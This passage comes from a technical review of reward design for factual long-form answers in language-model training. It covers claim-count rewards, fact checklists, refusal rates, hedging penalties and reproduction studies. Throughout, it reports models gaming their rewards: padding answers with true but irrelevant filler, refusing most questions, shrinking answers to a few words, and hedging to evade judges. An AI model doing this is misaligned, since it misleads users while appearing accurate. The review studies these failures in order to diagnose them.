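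The other replacement divided the number of claims in the new answer by the number in the old one, up to a maximum of 1. This did lengthen answers late in training, but accuracy was the lowest of the three methods on all three tests. The ratio counts false claims as well as true ones. Under an all-or-nothing reward, an answer with one error already gets no reward for accuracy, so further false claims raise the ratio without reducing the accuracy reward.

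Rewarding the number of claims worked better when the accuracy reward was proportional to the share of claims that were supported. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with this proportional reward, both with and without a term for the number of claims. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, the proportional reward alone raised precision from 0.53 to 0.65 and slightly lowered the number of supported claims. With the count added, precision was 0.57 and the number of supported claims was about a fifth higher than in the starting model. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the contrast is consistent with the arithmetic of their rewards. Some later rewards count only supported claims, alongside precision and relevance, so that false claims at least do not add to the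 count.

### A checklist of facts the model already knows

Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, designed their main method to reward particular facts rather than the number of claims. Before training, they have the starting model answer each question eight times, with enough randomness that the answers differ. They extract the claims, check them against Wikipedia, and keep those it supports. They then remove duplicates and unimportant items, which leaves a checklist of about 10 or 11 facts per question.

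During training, a judge marks each checklist item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The recall reward is the share of all items that are consistent. The precision reward is the share of consistent items among those the answer addresses, so leaving an item out lowers recall but not precision. Since an answer can also contain claims beyond the checklist, another model estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and the average is the truthfulness reward. The chosen weights are ¼ for recall, ¼ for precision and ½ for truthfulness, plus smaller terms for general quality, format and excessive length.

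The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B with these parts switched on and off. In the table, precision is the share of claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target (32 for LongWiki, 64 for LongFact), capped at 1. For the win rate, GPT-4.1 compared each trained model's LongFact answers with the starting model's for factuality and comprehensiveness.

| Reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
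|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.685 | 0.614 | – |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.793 | 0.633 | 36.8% |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.672 | 0.729 | 95.0% |
| Both | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.776 | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone cut LongWiki answers from about 21 supported claims to about 12. Adding the checklist prevented the loss and kept part of the gain in precision. In Li and colleagues' results, rewards based on FActScore lower recall only on LongWiki and raise it slightly on the other two tests that measure it, although they write that these rewards consistently sacrifice recall.

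On LongFact, the truthfulness-only model had higher precision than the starting model and slightly higher recall, yet its win rate, as judged by GPT-4.1, was only 36.8%. Recall here measures the number of supported claims, so an answer can reach the target without including what the reader most wanted to know. The high win rates for the other versions need some caution, because the starting model had no training in following instructions and worked from ten examples in its prompt.

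The source of the checklist affects what the model learns. Li and colleagues' lists contain only facts that the starting model had produced at least once in eight attempts, so the recall reward penalizes the model only for omitting facts it has some chance of knowing. Stronger models wrote the rubrics in *From Refuse to Richness*, which could include facts that the trained model didn't know. When coverage of those rubrics was the only reward, Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 16 to 36 claims, and the share of answers with no unsupported sentence fell from 21% to 10%.

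Giving equal weight to support and coverage worked much better. On questions about a supplied document, 78% of the DeepSeek model's answers had no unsupported sentences, compared with 37% before training and 76% under the reward for support alone. Its coverage rose to 0.73. The same mixture raised Qwen3-4B's coverage to 0.72, but only 61% of its answers had no unsupported sentences, compared with 81% under the reward for support alone.

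### When a shorter answer is the right one

A model should give short answers on subjects it has learned little about. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that training can produce this behavior. The training also used an all-or-nothing reward, and the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6. Correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost everything that disappeared was wrong. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges general helpfulness, the trained model's shorter answers won about as often as its answers had before training.

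Its refusals were also selective. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% of questions to 27%, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. When Chen and colleagues told the model to guess anyway, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training hadn't reduced its ability to answer the questions. Lin and colleagues' model in *FLAME* was similarly selective. It wrote a short biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew and a detailed one of the better-known actor Ji Sung.

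Chen and colleagues' reward resembles Wang and colleagues', but it fails an answer only if the retrieved documents contradict it. Wang and colleagues' stricter judge also fails true claims that the documents don't mention. Chen and colleagues also kept the penalty for drifting from the starting model and stopped training if the score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%. With a drift penalty of 0.001, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, and raising the penalty to 0.003 prevented this.

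The same defence applies to part of Wang and colleagues' results. Fewer than 30% of the claims in Qwen3-4B's original biographies were correct, so dropping most of them helped the reader. On LongFact, where nine claims in ten were already correct, the trained model avoided about 1.9 false claims per answer but lost about 9.5 true ones. Suppose a false claim does the reader 1 unit of harm and the loss of a needed true claim does 0.6. Training then prevents 1.9 units of harm per answer and causes 5.7 if the reader needed all the lost claims. The two amounts are equal only if the reader needed about a third of them.

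Readers can also notice a refusal more easily than an omission. Someone who gets "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but a short biography doesn't show whether the model left out facts it was unsure of or had nothing more to include. Wang and colleagues propose training models to answer tentatively at moderate confidence and to refuse only when confidence is low. This would need a reward that measures confidence reliably.

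## Factuality rewards that produce true but off-topic claims

A model can raise its factual precision by shortening its answers or by surrounding uncertain claims with safe ones. When researchers at Meta asked a model in training who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The reader probably wanted to hear about John Lennon, whom Wildes defended against deportation in the 1970s. The answer still scored well because it was detailed and nearly everything in it was true.

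A filler claim is a true claim that does not address the question. The Wildes example comes from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), first released in August 2025. They point out that a model could recite the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question and get very high scores for both precision and detail. (This Chen is not the lead author of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*.)

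### A reward with three terms

Chen and colleagues designed a reward to prevent both short answers and irrelevant ones:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that evidence supports. $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight the second and third terms. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1 instead.

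The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each additional supported claim worth less than the last. Both use counts from VeriScore, a tool that extracts the checkable claims from an answer, runs a Google search for each one, and has a model decide whether the results support it. The original tool took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, which made it fast enough to score answers during training.

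For the third term, the starting model acts as the judge. It writes its own answer to the question, then decides whether that answer or the one being scored is better. It is instructed to ignore length and not to verify any facts. Chen and colleagues call this the relevance term, but it measures general quality and could also penalize an answer for being badly organized or incomplete. The comparison isn't blind, since the judge can distinguish its own answer from the other.

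The team started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on about 3,000 questions, training it to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each one. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 4,000 questions.

### How safe claims raise the score

Because of the extra 1 in the denominator, one true claim scores 1/2 and fifty true claims score 50/51, or about 0.98, instead of both scoring 1. The first term therefore favors longer answers even when the detail weight $\lambda$ is zero, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* also points out.

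This effect fades quickly as answers grow. At 70% precision, an answer with ten claims scores 0.64, one with forty scores 0.68 and one with eighty scores 0.69. The extra 1 can stop answers from shrinking to a sentence or two, but it adds little reward for going from thirty claims to forty.

Safe claims provide a stronger reason. Adding a claim raises the expected value of the first term whenever the claim's probability of being supported exceeds the term's current value, $F/(T+1)$. An answer with 20 claims, 10 of them true, earns 10/21, or 0.48. Deleting five of the false claims raises this to 10/16, or 0.63. Keeping all the false claims and adding ten true ones raises it to 20/31, or 0.65. General statements about a profession, a place or a historical period are good candidates to add, because a model is much less likely to get them wrong than the details of one person's life.

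The all-or-nothing rewards in the previous section provide no such incentive, because a true addition doesn't make up for an error. A plain "I don't know" should earn about 0.8 under the reward that Wang and colleagues used. Under the reward in this section, it can earn at most the relevance bonus, because it contains no claims and the first two terms are therefore zero. An answer that admits ignorance and then adds a dozen safe facts about a related topic can earn more than 0.9. This difference may be why the first reward led to refusals and the second to answers like the one about Wildes.

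### Switching the terms on and off

Chen and colleagues trained versions of the model with different reward terms and tested them on six sets of questions. The table gives averages over the six sets. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared each version's answers with the starting model's, without using a rubric.

| Version | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
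| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.9% | 17.5 | not given | 51.0% |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

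Chen and colleagues warn that training for precision tends to produce shorter, less detailed answers. Their fine-tuning stage cut the number of supported claims by a quarter, but reinforcement learning on the precision term alone raised it to 30.0, above the starting model's 23.5, and more than halved the number of unsupported claims. Even so, GPT-4o preferred the new answers only 43.5% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to facts that were less relevant to the question.

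Adding the relevance term raised the win rate by 10.9 points without changing the claim counts much. Compared with the precision-only version, the version with precision and relevance had one fewer supported claim per answer and 0.7 more unsupported ones, so a score based on counting claims hardly differs between the two models. Chen and colleagues chose the version with both terms as their main model.

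Adding the detail term to the precision-only reward produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. The researchers found that the answers contained more general statements that were correct but less pertinent. The size of the change is puzzling because the detail term has a weight of only 0.01. In an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, one more true claim adds 0.0064 to the precision term and 0.0003 to the detail term. The table gives one result per version with no margin of error, so some of the difference between these two versions could be due to chance.

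At a weight of 0.1, the detail term lowers the confidence at which a further claim becomes worth stating in the same answer from 73% to 65%. The version with this weight made 11.4 more supported claims and 4.2 more unsupported ones than the version with a weight of 0.01. Its win rate fell below 50% again despite the relevance term.

A low win rate doesn't necessarily mean readers would be worse off. Chen and colleagues argue that even the best models are unreliable at judging whether a long answer is factual, so GPT-4o probably gave the precision-only version too little credit for removing twelve false claims per answer. The win rate is better evidence of relevance and general quality than of factuality. The researchers didn't have people check the answers, citing cost.

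The win rate also fell in a version trained without reinforcement learning. This model learned from pairs of stored answers to prefer the more precise one, using only pairs whose lengths differed by 10% or less. Precision rose to 67.8% and supported claims to 25.7, but the win rate fell to 37.8%. Matching the lengths may have kept the answers from shrinking, but their quality still dropped.

### Where the relevance bonus is too small

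The main model won at least half of the comparisons on five of the six question sets. The exception was Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions, where it won 47.1% even though the share of supported claims had risen from the starting model's 22.2% to 54.8%, and their number from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. The low win rate suggests that some of the extra claims were filler, though others may have been useful. In one example from Chen and colleagues, training brought out facts that the model already knew, such as a hospital's address.

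The reward makes off-topic answers more likely on subjects the model knows little about. Suppose the model can only write a relevant answer with one true claim out of five. That answer scores 1/6, or 0.17, plus 0.1 if the judge prefers it. An off-topic answer with fourteen true claims and no false ones scores 14/15, or 0.93, without the bonus. If the model knows the subject well and 30 of its answer's 40 claims are already true, adding ten true filler claims raises the score by only about 0.05, less than the 0.1 it would lose without the relevance bonus.

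### The same reward in other hands

Chen and colleagues' *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* compared its all-or-nothing reward with a graded VeriScore reward modeled on this one. In Qwen3-8B's long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 76.2% to 51.7% with the VeriScore reward and to 45.8% with the all-or-nothing reward. The score on AlpacaEval, the general helpfulness test, dropped by 22.8% with the VeriScore reward and by 1.4% with the all-or-nothing reward. The paper attributes the difference partly to the VeriScore reward's sensitivity to style and to errors in retrieval and checking, so filler may not be the whole cause.

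Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, also trained models with both rewards. With the three-term reward, Llama-3.1-8B's overall factuality score rose from 61.5 to 68.0. The whole gain came from recall, again measured as the number of supported claims relative to a target, which rose from 67.7% to 80.6%. Precision barely changed, from 62.9% to 63.0%. The model had learned to say more without becoming more reliable. On Factory-Hard, recall rose from 59.8% to 84.4%, but precision fell from 58.9% to 50.1%.

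The all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for additional claims, yet it raised Llama's recall just as much, to 81.0%, with precision at 62.6%. Something in the training other than the terms that reward extra claims must therefore have lengthened the answers. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the three-term reward slightly lowered both recall and the overall score. Whether a reward that favors more claims produces more of them seems to depend a good deal on the model and how it was prepared. Luo and colleagues did not score relevance separately, so their factuality figures don't measure how many of Llama's extra claims were filler.

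### An independent reproduction of five methods

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, from October 2026, is the broadest test of whether such methods work. A team from the Norwegian company Factiverse and several European universities rebuilt five of them: FactGRPO (the team's name for Chen and colleagues' method), FLAME (Lin and colleagues' method), FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH. None fully reproduced its published results. FLAME's gain in factuality held up, but it won 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons instead of the published 51.2%. The team used a newer judge and had to find substitutes for reward models that were never released, which may explain part of that gap.

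The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and ran the same tests on the resulting models. Two tests use short factual questions. The other two require long answers, which are biographies in one test and responses to general fact-seeking requests in the other, Alpaca-Fact. The team scored the long answers with VeriScore, then scored them again without crediting irrelevant claims. The F1 score combines precision with recall, which is measured against a target of 20 supported claims per biography.

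| Method | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Same, relevant claims only | Biography F1, relevant claims only | Alpaca-Fact precision | Same, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 | 58.2% | 47.1% |
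| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 | 10.1% | 9.7% |

With two exceptions, no method improved significantly on the starting model in any of the four tests. One is FAITH's precision on biographies when only relevant claims count. This gain means little, because FAITH's biographies averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims.

The second is FactGRPO's F1 score on biographies, again with only relevant claims earning credit. The gain is only 0.017, and it is no longer significant if the recall target is 23 claims instead of 20. The reward may not have caused the gain, since before the relevance filter was applied, the model's score fell from 0.394 after fine-tuning alone to 0.383 after reinforcement learning. However, FactGRPO also had significantly higher precision than the starting model when the team checked the biographies against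 Wikipedia instead of web search results.

This was a much weaker version of Chen and colleagues' training. The team ran 400 of about 3,700 steps and trained a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, instead of the whole model. The reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. On the original method's tests, precision rose by 1.1 points for biographies and 2.8 for Alpaca-Fact, about a tenth of the gains Chen and colleagues reported, and the number of supported claims fell. These results can't establish whether the full training works as published.

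FactGRPO also did worse than the starting model on short questions, but the reward did not cause this, since the scores were almost the same after the earlier fine-tuning stage. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, FactGRPO declined to answer 41% of the time, compared with 81% for the starting model, and was right on 9% of the questions it attempted, compared with 18%.

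### Answers that grew, disappeared or shrank to a word

Two of the other methods, both with rewards designed for short questions with a known answer, failed in more obvious ways. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a mistake. If the model's confidence is $p$, attempting an answer scores $3p - 1$ on average, so refusing scores higher whenever $p$ is below two thirds.

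Four of the team's KnowRL training runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of the time. Some of these runs used the learning rate in the released code, which was ten times the paper's, and others skipped the preliminary fine-tuning. A fifth run followed the published recipe, and its refusal rate stayed near 0.2%. The reward favored refusal in all five runs, but other training choices determined whether the model learned to refuse.

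The model that KnowRL's developers released declined 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the metric excludes refusals. On long answers in the common test, however, the team's own KnowRL model made more claims per biography than the starting model, and a smaller share of them were true.

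FAITH's very short answers come mainly from its fine-tuning data, which consists of short reference answers from quiz-like datasets. Average biography length fell from 274 words to 3 during fine-tuning and stayed there during reinforcement learning. The reward did not reverse this because it also accepts very short answers.

### How much filler did the reward cause?

The reproduction team found filler claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for all methods that wrote full-length answers. Subtracting the relevant supported claims from all supported claims gives about 1.1 filler claims per biography for FactGRPO and 1.4 for the starting model.

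On Alpaca-Fact, about 25% of FactGRPO's supported claims were irrelevant, compared with 20% for the starting model and 19% to 20% for the other methods with long answers, which is a slight sign of a shift. The reproduction used a tenth of the published training and provides only weak evidence that the reward increases filler. Chen and colleagues' own comparison, in which the relevance term raised the win rate but barely changed the counts, is better evidence.

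What the reproduction does show clearly is the incentive. Among FactGRPO's biographies, the reward rose with the number of filler claims. The team also collected answers that drifted away from their subject altogether and still earned a high score on the precision term:

- Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type. This scored 0.93.
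- Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84.
- For Rangi Te Kanawa, it gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

These answers came from a first run in which the team left out the relevance term. The team then repeated the training with the term and found no measurable benefit. The judge preferred the new model's answers about a third of the time, so the term added only 0.03 to the average reward, and filler still raised the total reward.

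Most of these answers at least include a disclaimer that the model lacks information about the person. A reader who notices the disclaimer loses some time but isn't misled, and may be better off than with a biography full of invented details. The answer about Rangi Te Kanawa is riskier, because a reader could mistake one person's career for another's.

### Why the metrics missed it

VeriScore supplied the counts for both the reward and the evaluation. To limit the effects of this overlap, Chen and colleagues used different models to extract and check claims in the final evaluation than they used for the reward. This guards against a model exploiting the quirks of one judge, but it can't reveal filler, because both versions of VeriScore count a true claim as a success whether or not it answers the question. GPT-4o's comparisons exposed the problem because they were not limited to counting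 claims.

SAFE, an older metric, checks whether each claim is relevant. VeriScore's developers dropped this step because they found that it also removed many claims worth verifying. That was reasonable for measuring factuality, but it meant that VeriScore did not penalize off-topic claims when it was later used as a reward. VeriScore can also count near-duplicates separately. In one biography, it counted the statements that a woman was a community leader and that she was an activist as two claims. In another, it accepted bare song titles as supported claims.

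When the reproduction team gave credit only for relevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for every model that wrote long answers, including the untrained one. These drops are upper bounds because the automatic filter also removed relevant claims. Two team members labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the filter was correct for about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A stricter filter of this kind, used as a reward, would therefore penalize a lot of relevant material. Wu and colleagues' relevance judge made a similar mistake with background information.

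Even after filler is filtered out, the remaining claims all count equally, regardless of importance. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested what this misses. They had GPT-4o write paragraph-length answers to 6,733 questions. For each answer, they made one version without the most important information and another with that information wrong. When the question is which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the original answer gives Apache, the second version omits that sentence but keeps the rest of the paragraph about his leadership and resistance, and the third gives Sioux.

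On questions with a single answer, removing the fact the reader had asked for barely changed the average FActScore, which was 82.6% before and 82.8% after, because the remaining claims were as accurate as before. Getting that fact wrong lowered the score only to 76.6%, since it was just one of about twenty claims.

Recall against a list of points drawn from source documents was better at detecting omissions. Even with every point weighted equally, it fell from 27.7% to 19.1% when the key information was missing. When Wanner and colleagues counted only the points that a model had labeled vital to the question, recall fell from 52.4% to 27.5%. Precision restricted to vital claims barely changed when the key information was missing (72.8% against 72.2%), although it dropped to 48.7% when the answer contained wrong facts. Precision assesses only the claims an answer contains, so reweighting those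 claims cannot reveal an omission.

These edits were deliberate, and Wanner and colleagues did not train any models on the scores. But the result matters for training, because a model that replaced a doubtful key fact with safe filler would keep or raise its precision. It could also keep its recall under a metric that only counts supported claims, as VeriScore does. A checklist of specific facts is harder to satisfy with filler. General remarks about immigration law would match nothing on a checklist about Leon Wildes like those Li and colleagues built, although they could still raise that reward's separate truthfulness term.

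Deciding which facts are vital is hard when the question is open-ended. In a biography, it isn't obvious whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. In Wanner and colleagues' test, 87% of the unedited answers to such questions already lacked at least one point that a model had labeled vital, and removing the key information raised the share only to 91%. The researchers leave open how much weight each claim should carry, since that would depend on what users want to know.

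## Penalties for false claims and the use of vague wording

A model that is unsure of a claim can drop it, surround it with safe claims, or keep it and add a hedge, which is wording such as "possibly" or "A or B" that avoids committing to a claim. If the reward penalizes only false claims, the model loses no reward by hedging as long as the hedged claim passes the check.

### How a hedge gets past the check

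Most factuality rewards first extract claims and then verify them, and a hedged claim can avoid a penalty at either step. Extractors select statements that evidence could settle. *AFaCTA* (2024), a paper on detecting factual claims, gives "Birmingham is small" as an example of a statement that tends not to count as verifiable, because "small" has no fixed standard. A metric like VeriScore therefore leaves out a sentence that is vague enough, so replacing a false claim with a vague one raises factual precision.

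At the second step, the judge may accept a disjunction such as "The bridge opened in 1931 or 1932", which is true if either year is right. Hedged claims also need less evidence. The judge's instructions in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) treat words like "likely" and "often" as part of the claim, so the evidence only has to support the hedged version. This is a fair reading, since a few exceptions don't refute "often".

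Hedging can fail to avoid the penalty, because claim extraction usually involves a model rewriting the sentence, and models sometimes drop hedges when they do this. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) follows a radiology finding through repeated paraphrases, in which "could be" turns into "may be present" and then "are present". If an extractor does the same, the judge checks a flat statement that the answer never made and can penalize an honest hedge as a confident error. Better extractors reduce the problem. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces one that identifies text that remains ambiguous in context. The source text supported 99% of the claims it extracted.

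### Honest uncertainty and evasion

Suppose a model is almost certain that a bridge opened in the early 1930s and 70% sure that the year was 1932. It could write any of these:

- **Precise:** "The bridge opened in 1932."
- **Properly uncertain:** "The bridge opened in the early 1930s, probably in 1932."
- **Evasive:** "The bridge may have opened at some point in the twentieth century."

The last two both contain a hedge and would probably both pass a judge, but the evasive sentence leaves out most of the information the model has, which the properly uncertain one includes. If the model had information only about the century, the vague sentence would be close to honest. A judge therefore can't tell evasion from honesty by the wording alone and has to compare it with the evidence behind it.

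*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) builds this comparison into a system that keeps each claim, replaces it with a less precise version or omits it, depending on how well the evidence supports each version. Its score rewards supported detail, gives nothing for an omission and penalizes unsupported claims, so a less precise statement is the right choice only when the precise one lacks support.

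### Typed errors and a hedging penalty for image descriptions

Image descriptions are convenient for testing this because the judge can see the same image as the model. *ClaimDiff-RL* (May 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write long captions. The model wrote eight captions for each of 10,000 images, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared each caption with a reference it had written itself. Gemini listed the concrete differences between the two and checked each against the image, so it could also find errors in the reference.

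For every difference, Gemini gives each caption either a clean mark or an error type, such as a wrong color or missing text, with a severity level. False content is level 3, missing or incomplete detail is level 2, and faults of style are level 1. The default weights for these levels are 1.6, 1.25 and 1. Let $D$ be the number of differences, $E_A$ the weighted errors in the model's caption and $E_B$ those in the reference. The two rewards are

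$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac12 - \frac{E_A - E_B}{2 \times 1.6\,D} \qquad R_{\text{actor-only}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{1.6\,D}$$

The relative reward is above ½ when the model's caption has fewer or milder errors than the reference. The actor-only reward, named for the paper's term for the model in training, leaves out the reference's errors. For example, if there are five differences, and the model's caption has one false claim and two omissions while the reference has one of each, then $E_A$ is 4.1 and $E_B$ is 2.85. The relative reward is then 0.42 and the actor-only reward is 0.49.

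A short or noncommittal caption might contain nothing for Gemini to dispute. With no differences there are no errors, so a careless version of the actor-only reward would give the caption the maximum score of 1. Both rewards instead give a fixed neutral score when there are no differences.

Gemini's instructions also count a hedge as an error when the image clearly supports a definite claim, and allow it when the image itself is unclear. As a further safeguard, the researchers multiply the reward by a penalty for ambiguity:

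$$R \leftarrow R \times \exp\bigl(-c \times \max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\bigr), \qquad c = 0.1$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of hedges that a program finds by matching a fixed list of patterns, including "possibly", "appears", "roughly", "hard to tell" and "X or Y". The free allowance $n_{\text{free}}$ is one hedge per 90 words, rounded down, so a 200-word caption is allowed two. One excess hedge multiplies the reward by 0.905, reducing it by about 10%, and five reduce it by 39%.

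In the five-difference example, a false claim lowers the relative reward by 0.1, and an excess hedge lowers it by about 0.05. If Gemini would accept the hedge, hedging raises the expected reward only when the model's confidence in the plain claim is below about 50%. Without the hedge penalty, it would do so whenever the model was less than certain. With ten differences, a false claim lowers the relative reward by only 0.05, and an excess hedge hardly ever raises the expected reward. In both cases, hedges within the allowance carry no penalty.

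The pattern list penalizes honest and evasive hedges equally, so "appears to read" gets the same penalty whether the sign in the picture is blurred or legible. Vague wording that matches none of the patterns, such as "a vehicle" for a red van, goes unpenalized unless Gemini marks the missing detail. *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that models may learn to hedge in ways the program doesn't detect.

### Hallucinated and missing facts

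For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on a single score from 0 to 10 that Gemini gave the whole caption, with and without access to the reference. The scoring instructions asked for coverage as well as accuracy and told Gemini to penalize strategic hedging, but also to penalize hallucination more than omission. The researchers then counted hallucinated and missing facts on 160 images with human-written descriptions.

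Under the whole-caption scores, hallucinated facts fell quickly and missing facts rose substantially, especially when Gemini saw no reference. Captions became much shorter while the reward increased. The actor-only reward steadily reduced hallucinations without a large rise in missing facts, and the relative reward kept missing facts low.

*ClaimDiff-RL* shows these trends as curves without listing the counts, but it gives exact scores on Capability, an outside captioning benchmark. The average score was 69.5 before reinforcement learning. It fell to 67.9 under whole-caption scoring with a reference and to 65.8 without one. The relative reward raised it to 71.5, and the actor-only reward left it almost unchanged at 69.3. The score for the number of objects in a picture fell from 44.1 to 31.1 under whole-caption scoring without a reference and rose to 49.8 under the relative reward.

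The researchers' table gives errors per caption on the 160 images for different severity weights under the relative reward. It lists the weights in the order style, omission, falsehood.

| Weights | Ambiguity penalty | Hallucinated facts | Missing facts | Hedges per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | no | 2.18 | 0.49 | not given |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | no | 1.60 | 0.76 | 1.75 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | no | 1.32 | 0.92 | not given |
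| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | yes | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Classifying errors by type doesn't remove the trade-off between hallucinated and missing facts, but it makes the trade-off visible. Moving from equal weights to the default ones removed about two hallucinated facts for each additional missing one. Moving from the default weights to the stronger ones removed 1.75 more for each further missing fact. The omission weight is 78% of the falsehood weight in the default setting and 75% in the stronger one. This change is so small that chance may explain part of the difference between the two settings' results.

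The researchers tested the hedging penalty by removing it. Without the penalty, the model used about twice as many hedges. With it, the rate ended up just below 1.1 per 100 words, the level above which the penalty applied, as one would expect if the model had learned to stay within the limit. Hallucinated and missing facts barely changed. On a separate set of 3,000 images, however, the model trained with the penalty made 0.68 more errors in its captions than Gemini, compared with 0.52 more without it, so the penalty may have slightly increased errors.

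This test shows that the penalty limits hedging, but not that training against false claims caused the hedging, because the paper gives no hedge rate for the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty and the hedge count also used the same list of patterns, so a switch to unlisted hedges would look like an improvement. The count of hallucinated facts excludes any claim that the image can't confirm or refute, so the model could also lower that count by making vague claims.

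Gemini also wrote the references, supplied the rewards and made the final counts. Three human experts checked about 300 of its labels and found 87% correct. When GPT-5.2 repeated the counts, its results correlated with Gemini's at 0.54 for hallucinated facts and 0.33 for missing ones, so the evidence about omissions is weaker.

### Little direct evidence from text

Few studies measure hedging before and after factuality training on text. Even *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which compares five methods on claim counts, precision and refusals, reports no hedge rate. It uses VeriScore, which counts only verifiable claims, so a fall in the number of claims could mean that answers became shorter, vaguer or both.

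A reward can nevertheless come to favor hedging without anyone intending it. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer, on 1,000 pairs. The preferred answers contained 6.05 hedge words on average and the rejected ones 4.43. On new pairs, the correlation between the model's preference and the difference in hedge words rose from 0.07 before training to 0.26 after it. The pairs were control data for a different experiment, and the preferred answers were also longer, so some of the apparent preference for hedging could be a preference for length.

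### Scores that reward not answering

Some evaluation metrics reward a model for not answering. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested leading models of the time on short factual questions without search. They point out that guessing maximizes plain accuracy, whereas skipping hard questions improves "attempted accuracy", the share of correct answers among the questions a model attempts. Their "hedging rate" is the share of questions a model doesn't attempt, so it measures non-answers rather than vague wording.

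OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and left 1.9% unattempted, while GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly and left 13.3% unattempted. GPT-5 was therefore more accurate on the questions it attempted, at 64.3% against 58.2% for o3. By subtraction, GPT-5 was wrong on about 31% of all questions and o3 on about 41%. Most readers would accept losing roughly one correct answer for every eight errors avoided. GPT-5 mini is more worrying. It left 67.6% of questions unattempted and answered only 16.0% correctly, yet its accuracy on attempted questions was 49.6%, slightly above that of GPT-5.1, which answered 43.2% of all questions correctly.

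Another part of the leaderboard, the document-based test FACTS Grounding, does address vague wording. Cheng and colleagues warn that a model could score well on such a test by avoiding specifics. In one of their examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" agrees with the document but gives no reasons. Two judge models check whether each answer addresses the request, and answers that fail this check count as inaccurate. Because the check gives a single verdict on the whole answer, it works best against answers that are vague throughout, and an answer that is specific on nine points and evasive on the tenth could still pass.

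### Do hedges mark the errors?

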